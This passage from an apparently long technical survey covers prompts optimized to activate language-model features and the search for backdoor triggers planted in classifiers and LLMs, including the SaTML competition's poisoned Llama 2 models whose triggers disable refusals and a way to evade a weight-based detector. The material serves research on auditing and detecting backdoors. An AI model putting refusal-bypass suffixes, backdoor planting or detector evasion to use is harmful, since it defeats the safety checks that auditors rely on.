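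Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on a set of 1,000 examples in which they had replaced the instructions with nonsense versions and kept the normal answers. In direct comparisons, these models won 49.7 percent of the time on average against models trained on the readable instructions. A model could learn a good deal from the normal answers alone, so the better baseline is a model trained with empty instructions. On a collection of other tests, Llama 3 70B scored 0.760 after training on readable instructions, 0.748 on nonsense ones and 0.631 on empty ones. The nonsense instructions therefore contained information that the model could learn from.

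The paper's title refers to Ilyas and colleagues' work on adversarial images, but the parallel is limited. Their classifiers learned from changes people could not see, whereas people can see many of the useful words in these strings.

Keyword extraction is the best-supported explanation, although it does not explain why word order matters. A harder test would start from arbitrary tokens, exclude the original words and their close synonyms, and measure how well the resulting prompts transfer between models trained on different data. Prompts that still transferred well would be much stronger evidence that models share a way of processing text that people cannot follow.

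## Prompts optimized to activate one feature of a language model

The searches in the previous section targeted a language model's output. A search can also target one neuron or sparse autoencoder feature inside the model, which is the closest text equivalent of feature visualization. Researchers usually interpret such a feature by reading the passages in a text collection that activate it most, but an optimized prompt could reveal responses that those passages don't show.

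This kind of search was applied to text later than to images because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a search can adjust the embeddings instead, but often ends at an embedding far from that of any real token.

They tried a compromise, the Gumbel-Softmax method. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had used it on an earlier model to find short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than a simple search of a text collection did. Each position in the prompt holds a mixture of tokens with weights

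`softmax(z/T)`

where z holds the numbers that the search adjusts and T is a temperature that falls as the search proceeds. If two tokens have z values of 2 and 1, their weights are 73 and 27 percent at T = 1, but 99 and 1 percent at T = 0.2. The mixture therefore narrows to a single token.

On BERT, the sentences soon turned to gibberish. Each search started from one of the ten sentences in a text collection that most activated the neuron, yet many searches ended with a lower activation than they started with. A token that is useful in a mixture may be useless alone, and vice versa. In one case, "hands" was the best word for a position, but the search gave it very little weight early on and ended up with only three word fragments to choose from, all of which hardly activated the neuron.

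### A set of prompts from readable to strange

GCG avoids mixtures by scoring real tokens, but it also tends to return gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty on improbable text, so that the search maximizes

`f(t) − λC(t)`

Here f is the activation that the prompt t produces, and C is the cross-entropy of t. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the prompt's tokens, where p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power C. Extracts of 12 tokens from the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, had an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1.

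The best λ varies by feature. The method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), therefore keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10.

1. The program starts with random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. It computes gradients for each prompt and shortlists 512 tokens per position, as in GCG.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed.
4. From all 256 variants, it picks the best one for each λ. The same variant can win several places.

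The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, because the search otherwise gets stuck. The user then chooses from prompts that range from fairly readable to highly activating.

The fluency penalty is an imposed prior, like the image regularizers described earlier. For a prompt of n tokens, C is −log p(t)/n, so the objective matches the formula in the first section with β = n/λ. With 12 tokens, β is 1.2 at λ = 10 and 120 at λ = 0.1. But Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the model under study and to measure fluency, so the prior came from the same weights as the neurons. They also found that measuring fluency with larger models gave prompts that were easier to understand, so a prompt's clarity depends partly on which model measures fluency.

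### One neuron at three fluency weights

Thompson and colleagues published seven prompts from one run for neuron 2 in layer 12 of Pythia-12B. Three of them show the effect of λ. The last three columns show the formula's results for the published activations and perplexities.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Score at λ = 0.1 | at λ = 0.4 | at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 57 | 4.21 | 2.99 | 0.56 |
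| "TeV. Yet our own modest on was not entirely escaped un" | 6.32 | 1,297 | 5.60 | 3.45 | −0.85 |
| "WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.75 | 5,928 | 5.88 | 3.27 | −1.94 |

The third prompt ranks first at the lowest weight, the second at the middle weight and the first at the highest. All seven prompts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", but their openings differ. One plausible reading is that the neuron responds to phrases such as "not escaped entirely unscathed", and that the fluency penalty favored the opening "KESTON has".

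The shared ending is weaker evidence than it looks, because prompts from one run can derive from the same earlier prompt. Repeating the search several times from different random starts would show whether it keeps finding the same words.

### Beyond the dataset examples

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10. The prompts that activated it most strongly contained phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", the Spanish word "ejemplo", or misspellings such as "exmaple". Some combined several of these, as in "example f.ie.", which would be almost impossible to find in the training data. They suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately and that a prompt can raise the activation by including more than one.

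The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the search only once might have missed the pattern. Many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5, so "example" describes only the neuron's highest activations.

The researchers compared these prompts with the 64 most activating extracts from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of ordinary text, the optimized prompts scored 1 to 1.5 units higher. In a broader test on random directions in the model's activations, EPO clearly beat a scan of 100 million tokens when there was no limit on how improbable its prompts could be. But the scan did slightly better when the researchers kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

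Optimized prompts can help correct an interpretation based on dataset examples. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) had labeled one feature of Gemma 1 2B "something is prohibited". In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, they report that the optimized prompts for this feature were mostly about meetings, and they conclude that their label was probably wrong.

### Measuring activation and fluency together

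*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces 715 tasks for comparing such methods. In 205 of them, the method has to activate a sparse autoencoder feature. In another 500, it has to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. The remaining ten involve models with planted triggers, which the next section covers.

The benchmark measures how strongly the text produces the intended effect and how fluent it is. For features, the researchers divide the activation by the highest activation among examples from a text collection, so a value above 1 means the text activates the feature more strongly than any of those examples. They measure fluency by cross-entropy and count only texts with values between 3 and 9, since very low values often indicate repetition.

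They also tested two extensions of EPO. The search can get stuck when it changes one token at a time, because a fluent improvement may require several changes at once. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and proposes new ones. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation, along with some others chosen at random. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, rewrites the rest.

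The table gives results for 102 features of Gemma 2 2B.

| Source of the text | Average relative activation | Features on which it beat EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6% |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | 4% |
| GPT-4o, shown a description and the top dataset examples | 0.45 | 3% |

The lead over dataset examples is large, but the gains from the two extensions are modest. With the margin of error, EPO-Inpainting's 60 percent could be as low as 50.5 percent. The ranking also changed when the target was the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak activation. EPO-Inpainting then only tied with dataset examples, and GCG beat it on 60 percent of features.

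The fluency limit is also generous. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, so even the "WESTINGTON" prompt would qualify by Pythia's measure. Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their average ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94). However, the texts came from four methods of very different fluency, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

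Fluent text can also produce the right effect for the wrong reason. In a story about economists judging a healthcare plan, the target word was "rash" in the sense of hasty, but EPO wrote about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely as a skin condition. EPO inserted the target word itself in eight of 20 sampled stories. GPT-4o, which was told the target word, beat EPO on 87.5 percent of the stories, so gradients offer little advantage when a capable writer already knows what the text should achieve.

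Optimized prompts are more useful when the description of a feature is wrong. For one feature, the dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but the EPO methods reached higher activations with prompts that mentioned famous people from the past.

### Does fluency help the search?

For images, a regularizer can help a search escape a poor local maximum. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether the fluency penalty does the same for text. They added it to GCG with λ between 0.3 and 9 and ran the search on 50 features, chosen mainly because they had been difficult for GCG. Higher λ led to lower activations across the whole set.

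Their own method, ADAPT, therefore applies the penalty late. It first builds prompts token by token from the model's own predictions, keeping those with the highest activations. It then alternates at random between GCG's gradient-guided swaps and swaps that the model's predictions suggest. The prompts belong to three separate groups, so that variations on one early success cannot crowd out the rest. The fluency weight in round k is

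`λₖ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(k − m)))`

where m is the round in which the weight reaches half its maximum and s sets how abruptly it rises.

Cardoso and colleagues compared the methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they divided the best prompt's activation by that of the top dataset example and ranked the prompt among the top 15 examples. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of the features, higher than EPO on 78.6 percent, and higher than BEAST, which searches without gradients, on 84.0 percent.

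GCG beat EPO on 63 percent of features in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92 percent in ContextBench. These results are compatible because ContextBench excluded most of GCG's prompts as not fluent enough, while Cardoso and colleagues counted only activation. They also gave GCG six independent starts, which help because its results vary from run to run.

Three people, including one of the researchers, then rated how well the prompts for 60 features showed the same pattern as the dataset examples. A rating of 1 meant no discernible pattern, 3 meant a pattern understandable only with the help of the examples, 4 meant a clear pattern that differed from the examples in some way, such as language, and 5 meant an obvious match. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

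ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's. Adding a fluency penalty of λ = 1 to GCG made no significant difference. For GCG without the penalty, prompts that activated the feature more strongly were easier to interpret (correlation 0.645), so a prompt can show a feature's pattern clearly without being a readable sentence.

The raters saw an explanation of each feature and its dataset examples alongside the prompts, so they judged whether they could recognize a known pattern, which is easier than discovering it from the prompt. Only prompts that matched the dataset could get the top rating, so a prompt that correctly revealed a different response would be rated lower. If the examples create an illusion like the one in BERT, a prompt could even be rated highly for repeating the same mistake.

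### Which words the feature needs

Shabalin and colleagues found that the fluency penalty added words to the optimized prompts that had nothing to do with the feature. At the start of a text, Gemma gave high probability to odd fragments such as "increa" and "secon", so these fragments dominated the first position of the prompts. The researchers fixed this by placing the usual opening of a chat before each prompt. For a feature that depended on only the last few tokens, a stronger penalty made the earlier words more fluent, but those words did not help explain the feature.

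Readable words in an optimized prompt can also come from the starting prompt. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) used EPO to find prompts that steer models away from traits such as sycophancy. The strongest prompts were often fragmented or mixed several languages. Searches that began with a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" produced more fluent prompts.

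Replacing tokens one at a time can show which ones the feature's activation depends on. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements from the gradient shortlist at each position and recorded how far the activation fell with the best and the worst of them. If the activation falls sharply even with the best replacement, the exact token probably matters.

Which words seem necessary to activate a feature depends strongly on the replacements tested. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a gradient search to find single tokens that would switch off chosen features of Gemma 2 9B. About 90 percent of the attempts succeeded, even though each could change only the token at one given position. A simple classifier could usually still detect the text's general subject from the model's activations. When a language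 model replaced a word with a synonym instead, none of the chosen features switched on or off. A test that used the most disruptive replacements would make nearly every word look necessary, while one that used synonyms could miss words that matter.

A fairer test would draw replacements from a language model's predictions for each position and measure the typical loss:

`loss = 1 − (median activation after replacement / original activation)`

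Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on "The shop sells fruit, for example". If the median activation is 7.8 after replacing "fruit", 6 after replacing "for" and 0.8 after replacing "example", the fractional losses are 0.03, 0.25 and 0.90. The activation depends strongly on "example" and hardly at all on "fruit", which probably came from the fluency penalty or the starting prompt. The origin of "for" is less clear, because the penalty favors it before "example" and the feature also responds to it slightly. Repeating the search without the penalty, from several random starts, would show whether optimizing for the feature alone still produces "for".

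Replacing a token is safer than removing it, because removal shifts all the later tokens and can join words that did not belong together. But replacing tokens one at a time misses redundancy. In "example f.ie.", either phrase alone might keep the neuron active, so the test should also replace both at once.

Similarly, EPO-Inpainting keeps the most active tokens during the search and rewrites the others. However, a feature can be active on one token because of an earlier one. If a feature is most active on the word after "for example", EPO-Inpainting might keep that word and rewrite the phrase that caused the activation.

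## Searching for triggers that were planted on purpose

Researchers don't know in advance what a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature responds to, so they have to judge an optimized input against other imperfect evidence, such as dataset examples. They can avoid this problem by choosing a trigger, such as a small picture or a phrase, and training the network to behave in an unusual way whenever the input contains it. Researchers call the trigger and the behavior together a backdoor, or trojan. They can then search for inputs that cause the behavior and compare what they find with the trigger they planted.

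That answer may be incomplete, because other inputs can cause the same behavior even though nobody trained the model to respond to them. Planted triggers may also be easier to find than ordinary faults, since planting one tends to create a very strong association. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invites entries to a contest based on such triggers, acknowledges that some real faults will not resemble planted ones and calls the test a basic sanity check.

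### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trigger made the network choose a particular wrong class, such as "bullfrog" for photographs with a smiley emoji. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often they worked |
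|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

The researchers then used nine methods to search for images that raised the score of the wrong class, and kept each method's best 10 images out of 100. A different group of 100 people saw each method's images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. No method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none reliably revealed the style triggers. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods and did slightly better than the others, but its lead over the best of the other groups was not statistically significant.

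The way the search represented the image made a large difference. Two methods maximized the same output unit of the same network, but the one that used the Fourier parameterization was among the least helpful, while the one that drew the image with a small auxiliary network was among the most helpful. A trigger may therefore be missing from an optimized image because of the prior that the representation imposes. Visualizing hidden units associated with the wrong class worked less well than visualizing the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that single units add distracting detail.

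They also tested 16 saliency methods on the easier task of marking a patch trigger that was already in the image. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

The survey cannot fully distinguish a search that failed from one that found a different cause of a high score. The emoji raises the "bullfrog" score, but so does a picture of a bullfrog. A search that produced a bullfrog would be correct, but it would not help anyone pick the emoji. This problem is probably worst for the four objects, which worked as triggers less than half the time and so were a weaker way to raise the score.

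### 1,000 triggers in a language model

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, used two Pythia models, each with 1,000 planted pairs of trigger and target. The pairs covered 100 target texts, such as harmful computer commands, with ten trigger phrases for each. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 guesses at the triggers.

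Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two measures that determined the ranking. The first compares the text that the model produces after each guess with the target, so it shows whether the guess forces the target. The second, called recall, compares the guesses with the true triggers:

`recall = average over true triggers y of [max over guesses x of BLEU(x, y)]`

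Both measures, like BLEU itself, run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Forcing the target | Matching the true triggers |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ, searches over embeddings and moves them to the nearest tokens | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA, uses Gumbel-Softmax mixtures | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT, a method based on HotFlip | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| ARCA, a token-by-token search | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
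| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Randomly sampled sentences similar to the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |

The team that won on the smaller model also developed EPO. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), they attribute much of their success to better settings, which cut the average search from 120 to 17 seconds, and to a score that concentrates on the target's least likely tokens. The public version of GCG got almost none of the targets out of the same model. An auditor who had tried only that version might have wrongly concluded that the targets were nearly unreachable.

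Even random sentences score slightly above zero on recall, because BLEU gives partial credit for shared words and recall takes the best of 20 guesses. The winning recall of 0.167 therefore does not mean that the search found one trigger in six. According to Straznickas and colleagues, nobody found the intended triggers. So a search can control a model's output almost perfectly and still reveal nothing measurable about the phrases that someone trained into it.

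### Why the search finds other triggers

The prompts that forced the targets are unintended triggers, inputs that produce the planted behavior although nobody trained the model to respond to them. The planting may have done little to make some of them work, since Cherepanova and Zou used GCG to force exact sentences from models that had no planted triggers.

The number of possible prompts also makes unintended triggers likely. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Even if only one in 10³⁰ forced a given target, there would be about 10¹⁷ of them, compared with ten planted ones. Entrants had the weights of the original and altered models, so running the same search on both would show how much the planting contributed.

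A search could still favor the true triggers if they were local optima, meaning that they scored better than any nearby prompt. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG from true triggers. GCG stayed at about 33 percent of them in the final phase of the competition, but at only 5.5 percent in an earlier practice phase. The real share of local optima could be even lower, because GCG tests only some of the possible swaps.

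GCG found large improvements near the true triggers. Fifty steps reduced the target's negative log-probability by 30 percent in the final phase and 70 percent in the practice phase. If a true trigger gave the target a log-probability of −1, for example, these steps would raise the target's probability from 37 percent to 50 percent and 74 percent, respectively. The researchers tried several other scores meant to favor the true triggers, but none worked.

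A plausible reason is that ordinary training can succeed without making a trigger better than nearby prompts. The planted behavior works as soon as each target token is the model's most likely next token, and some nearby prompts may happen to work even better. The organizers used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers harder to find, which may explain why more of them were local optima in the final phase. The targets were also harder to force from random starting prompts in that phase.

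Planting many triggers may also have changed the model in a more general way. Straznickas and colleagues started the search for one target's trigger from the known trigger for an unrelated target. This was much faster than starting from random tokens or ordinary text, and sometimes took only one to three steps. They speculate that fine-tuning had created a connected region of inputs that leads to the planted targets. If so, a known trigger already lies in that region, and a small change is enough to select another target. Nobody in the competition tested this explanation directly.

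The team used the shortcut by filling its pool of starting prompts with known triggers. Many searches therefore began from real triggers, but the team's recall was no better than that of random sentences. The region, if it exists, must contain many prompts besides the planted ones.

### Comparing five poisoned models

Entrants in a 2024 competition at the SaTML conference found closer matches to the true triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama 2 7B, each with a different planted trigger. Each copy normally refused harmful requests, but stopped refusing when its trigger was added to the end. Entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers to a whole set of requests as unsafe as possible. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to less safe ones.

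| Suffix | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 |
| First-placed team | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 |
| Second-placed team | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 |

The top two teams relied on a clue in the weights. All five models came from the same original, but each had seen the tokens of its own trigger unusually often in training, so the embeddings of those tokens should have moved further than others. For each token, the first-placed team measured

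`distance = ‖v(token, model r) − v(token, model s)‖`

where v is the token's embedding. The team kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances between model r and each of the other models, and then only those that appeared in all four lists. This reduced a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the other. With 50 candidates, there are about 3 × 10⁸ possible prompts of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. A random search then became practical.

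Krystof Mitka, who placed second, averaged the distances in a similar way and then looked for the best order of the candidate tokens. Mitka recovered model 4's trigger exactly, and model 5's except for a final punctuation mark. For model 5, the embeddings revealed only some of the fragments, and Mitka guessed the rest from their meaning after the organizers announced that some triggers were readable English.

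Model 4 also has the clearest example of an unintended trigger. The first-placed team used gradients to find tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely, and built a suffix from them. This suffix lowered the average reward to −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger, and shared no tokens with it. Another team's suffix reached −6.0. An auditor who looked only for unsafe answers would have chosen the wrong suffix, but Mitka found the planted one by using the embeddings.

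No submission beat the planted trigger on the other four models. Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers set a strong upper bound on how much unwanted behavior a suffix can cause. However, model 4 is an exception, and only 12 teams submitted valid entries.

Entrants in both competitions could compare the altered model with its original, so access to weights does not by itself explain the difference between the competitions' results. In 2023 each model contained 1,000 triggers, many of them ordinary phrases, so perhaps no single token stood out. In 2024 each model had one trigger, which the organizers put into a quarter of the training examples. They note that auditors will rarely have several copies of a model with different triggers, and that triggers might be harder to find if a smaller share of the examples were poisoned.

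### How training shapes the loss around a trigger

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, examined how the intensity of training affects the search. They planted triggers in small text classifiers based on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and tested three detectors. Two of the detectors use trigger inversion, which means searching for a text t that minimizes

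`L(t) = average over clean texts x of [−log P(target class | x with t added)]`

A detector reports a backdoor if it finds a trigger t with a very low loss. The third detector is a separate classifier that examines statistics of the weights.

With moderate training, the loss fell gradually toward the true trigger, where it was about 0.6. With conservative training, which stops as soon as the trigger works, the loss also fell toward the trigger but was still about 5.0 there, so the detector would dismiss the trigger even if a search found it. With aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and the gradient mostly vanished in a wide area around it.

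A simple formula shows how a gradient can disappear. Suppose the loss at distance d from the trigger is

`L(d) = 5 − 5·exp(−d²/(2w²))`

where w is the width of the dip around the trigger. At d = 3, the slope is about 1.2 if w = 2, but about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ if w = 0.3. Both dips have the same lowest point, but a search that starts at d = 3 can find only the wide one.

Conservative and aggressive training each made the triggers harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, the accuracy of the weight-based detector fell from 100 percent to 0. The experiments cover only one kind of small classifier, but they are consistent with the results of the 2023 challenge. Neighboring prompts that also work can guide a search toward the true trigger, but the search may settle on one of them instead. If only the true trigger works, it is the best answer, but the search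 has little to guide it there.

### Inversion with assumptions about what a trigger is

Newer inversion methods also use information about how a trigger differs from other inputs with the same effect. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted the phrase "Tell me seriously." in versions of FLAN-T5 small, a Google language model, so that the models classified any movie review containing the phrase as positive. Words of praise such as "magnificent" also legitimately push a review toward "positive", so a search for the trigger has to exclude them.

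The researchers first removed words that the model already associated strongly with either answer before the planting. They then ranked each candidate z by

`L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)`

where a lower value is better. M is the average probability of a review's true class minus that of the target class, after z has been added. K is the average similarity between the model's internal response to z and its responses to genuine texts of the target class. The search ranks all remaining single tokens, keeps the best 20, adds another token to each in every possible order, and repeats this up to three tokens.

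"Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The researchers list the best three-token candidates for two of the models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. Other words on the lists, such as "relief", had no connection with the trigger, so an auditor would still have to choose among the candidates.

K is a strong imposed prior. In the main experiments λ was 40, so a difference of 0.05 in similarity counted as much as the full range of M, from −1 to 1. This is less worrying because the trigger's rank was stable over a wide range of λ. But the prior suits a trigger unrelated to sentiment, and could hide one that resembles ordinary evidence for the target class. The search also stopped at three tokens, which is the true phrase's length by the researchers' count, and the model had only two possible answers.

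*CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several inversion methods on FLAN-T5 and Qwen3 models. Its own method, a search over discrete tokens, recovered triggers far better than the others. Those sometimes found a one-token trigger but did much worse on the phrase "Tell me seriously."

Inversion can also work without a known target. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for triggers that an attacker plants in a pre-trained model to survive later training. It searches for several words at once, and the score rises when texts containing the same word have similar internal representations that differ from those of clean texts and of texts containing the other words. In a poisoned BERT model, the representations of clean texts and of the same texts with a trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean model. Patronus detected at least 98.3 percent of backdoors in tests on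 15 models. The method relies on planted triggers grouping texts in this way.

A scanner from Microsoft makes use of memorization. It tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training examples, looks for text that recurs in them, and ranks the candidate triggers by their effects on the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and none of 13 clean models. Like Baker and colleagues' method for toy networks, it uses what the model has learned from its training data to narrow the search. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

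*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports cases in which its method found prompts related to a model's trigger, but none of these prompts set off the planted behavior. For a model with a trigger about deployment, the method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first. For another model, whose trigger came from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing an archaic character. Such prompts would help an auditor guess the subject of a trigger. This is almost the opposite of the failure in the 2023 challenge, where the winning GCG prompts produced the behavior without revealing the subject.

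### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the model's weights instead of searching for inputs. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the user instead. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with correct answers.

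The method asks how strongly the changes made by fine-tuning act on each token. For one layer, it computes

`σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖`

where ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference, and x(k) is the input that token k produces at that layer in the original model. The auditor has to run the original model to get x(k), but never the suspect one.

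A large σ is not enough, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the model learns. In two unrelated clean models, the values of σ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's σ with its average μ and standard deviation s among pairs of clean fine-tuned models:

`z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)`

Invented numbers show the effect:

| Token | σ | μ | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
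| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

"The" has the larger σ, but the σ of "ledger" is unusual for that token. In a comparison on three triggers, the method found all three when it standardized σ for each token and none when it didn't.

Khilar fixed the rules before testing the method on new triggers. The top-ranked token, out of about 50,000, was part of the true trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. An auditor would then have to work out the rest of the phrase, but could test likely completions by running the model.

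The method finds a trace of the trigger, which is not necessarily what makes the trigger work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the planted behavior still appeared in 97 percent of cases. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. An attacker who knows the method can also evade detection. When Khilar added a penalty on the statistic during training, the method failed on both triggers tested and the backdoors kept working. None of the models had more than about 500 million parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

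The methods differ considerably in what an auditor must already have:

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG in the 2023 challenge | Weights, exact target text | Forced the targets but found no true triggers |
| Embedding comparison in 2024 | Weights of several models from one original, with different triggers | One exact trigger, and one missing a punctuation mark |
| Inversion by Li, Yang and colleagues | Internal activations, original model, 50 clean texts per class | Whole phrase or parts of it near the top of a list |
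| Zhao and colleagues' Patronus | Full weights, a small set of clean texts | Candidate triggers, without a known target |
| Khilar's weight statistic | Suspect and original weights, about five clean fine-tuned models | One token of the trigger |

### The parts of the model that a trigger uses

In poisoned BERT models, some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, concentrate on the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this concentration in the top 1 percent of heads. It was 0.89 for trigger tokens in poisoned models and 0.21 for the same tokens in clean models, while other tokens scored 0.08 in both. The pattern appears only when the input contains the trigger, so it can help confirm a candidate trigger but not find one.

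*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers during pre-training. Each trigger is three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French or German.

To find the heads involved, the researchers ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, also three Latin words with the same number of tokens. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on texts with the real trigger, and measured

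`Δ = log P(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log P(y | fake trigger)`

where y is the first token of the continuation in French or German. A large Δ means that the head carries information that helps cause the switch. The researchers repeated this without triggers, comparing English texts with texts in the other language, to find the heads that normally determine the output language.

The lists of the ten most important heads from the two experiments had three to six heads in common. Dividing the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both lists gives an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 by chance. The planted behavior therefore depends partly on components that the model already uses for ordinary text. The model recognizes the trigger much earlier, in the first 7.5 to 25 percent of its layers.

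This arrangement could explain why unintended triggers are common. A search that targets the output only has to activate the components that produce the behavior, not the part of the model that detects the planted phrase. Khilar's statistic is computed from early layers, where a model is more likely to distinguish the true trigger from similar phrases. Lasnier and colleagues did not search for unintended triggers, so the explanation is still untested.

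The evidence for shared components is also stronger for German than for French. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations much less predictable but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default language for these models. They leave open whether harmful planted behaviors also use a model's existing components or need new ones.

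## What an optimized attack tells red teams about a language model

Red teams attack a system to find its faults before anyone else does. The 2023 trojan competition showed that a search can force almost any output without revealing the planted trigger. Red teams that search for prompts therefore need to distinguish four claims.

| Claim | Does it follow from the search? | What else a red team needs |
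|---|---|---|
| A failing input exists | Yes, if the response really is a failure | A reliable judge of responses |
| The model is likely to fail in ordinary use | No | How often users write such inputs, and how often the model then fails |
| The input shows why the model fails | No | Experiments on the prompt, the training data or the model's internals |
| A model that resists the search is safe | No | Evidence about inputs that the search could not reach |

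### Checking that the model failed

Whether a search has found a failing input depends on who or what judges the response. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, searched six open-weight models for strange or harmful behavior and used another language model as the judge. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Automated searches often exploit such errors, especially when the real behavior is hard to produce. The researchers had people review what the search found and revised the judge's rules until its labels matched the reviewers'.

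Chance causes a second problem, because chat models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and draws ten responses to each. About four of the prompts will fail at least twice by luck, which looks like a failure rate of 20 percent or more. A search that keeps the prompts with the highest measured failure rates will keep these. Drawing new responses after the search corrects the error. When Chowdhury and colleagues did this, some behaviors appeared in only 1 percent of responses and others appeared consistently.

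### From a failing prompt to a probability

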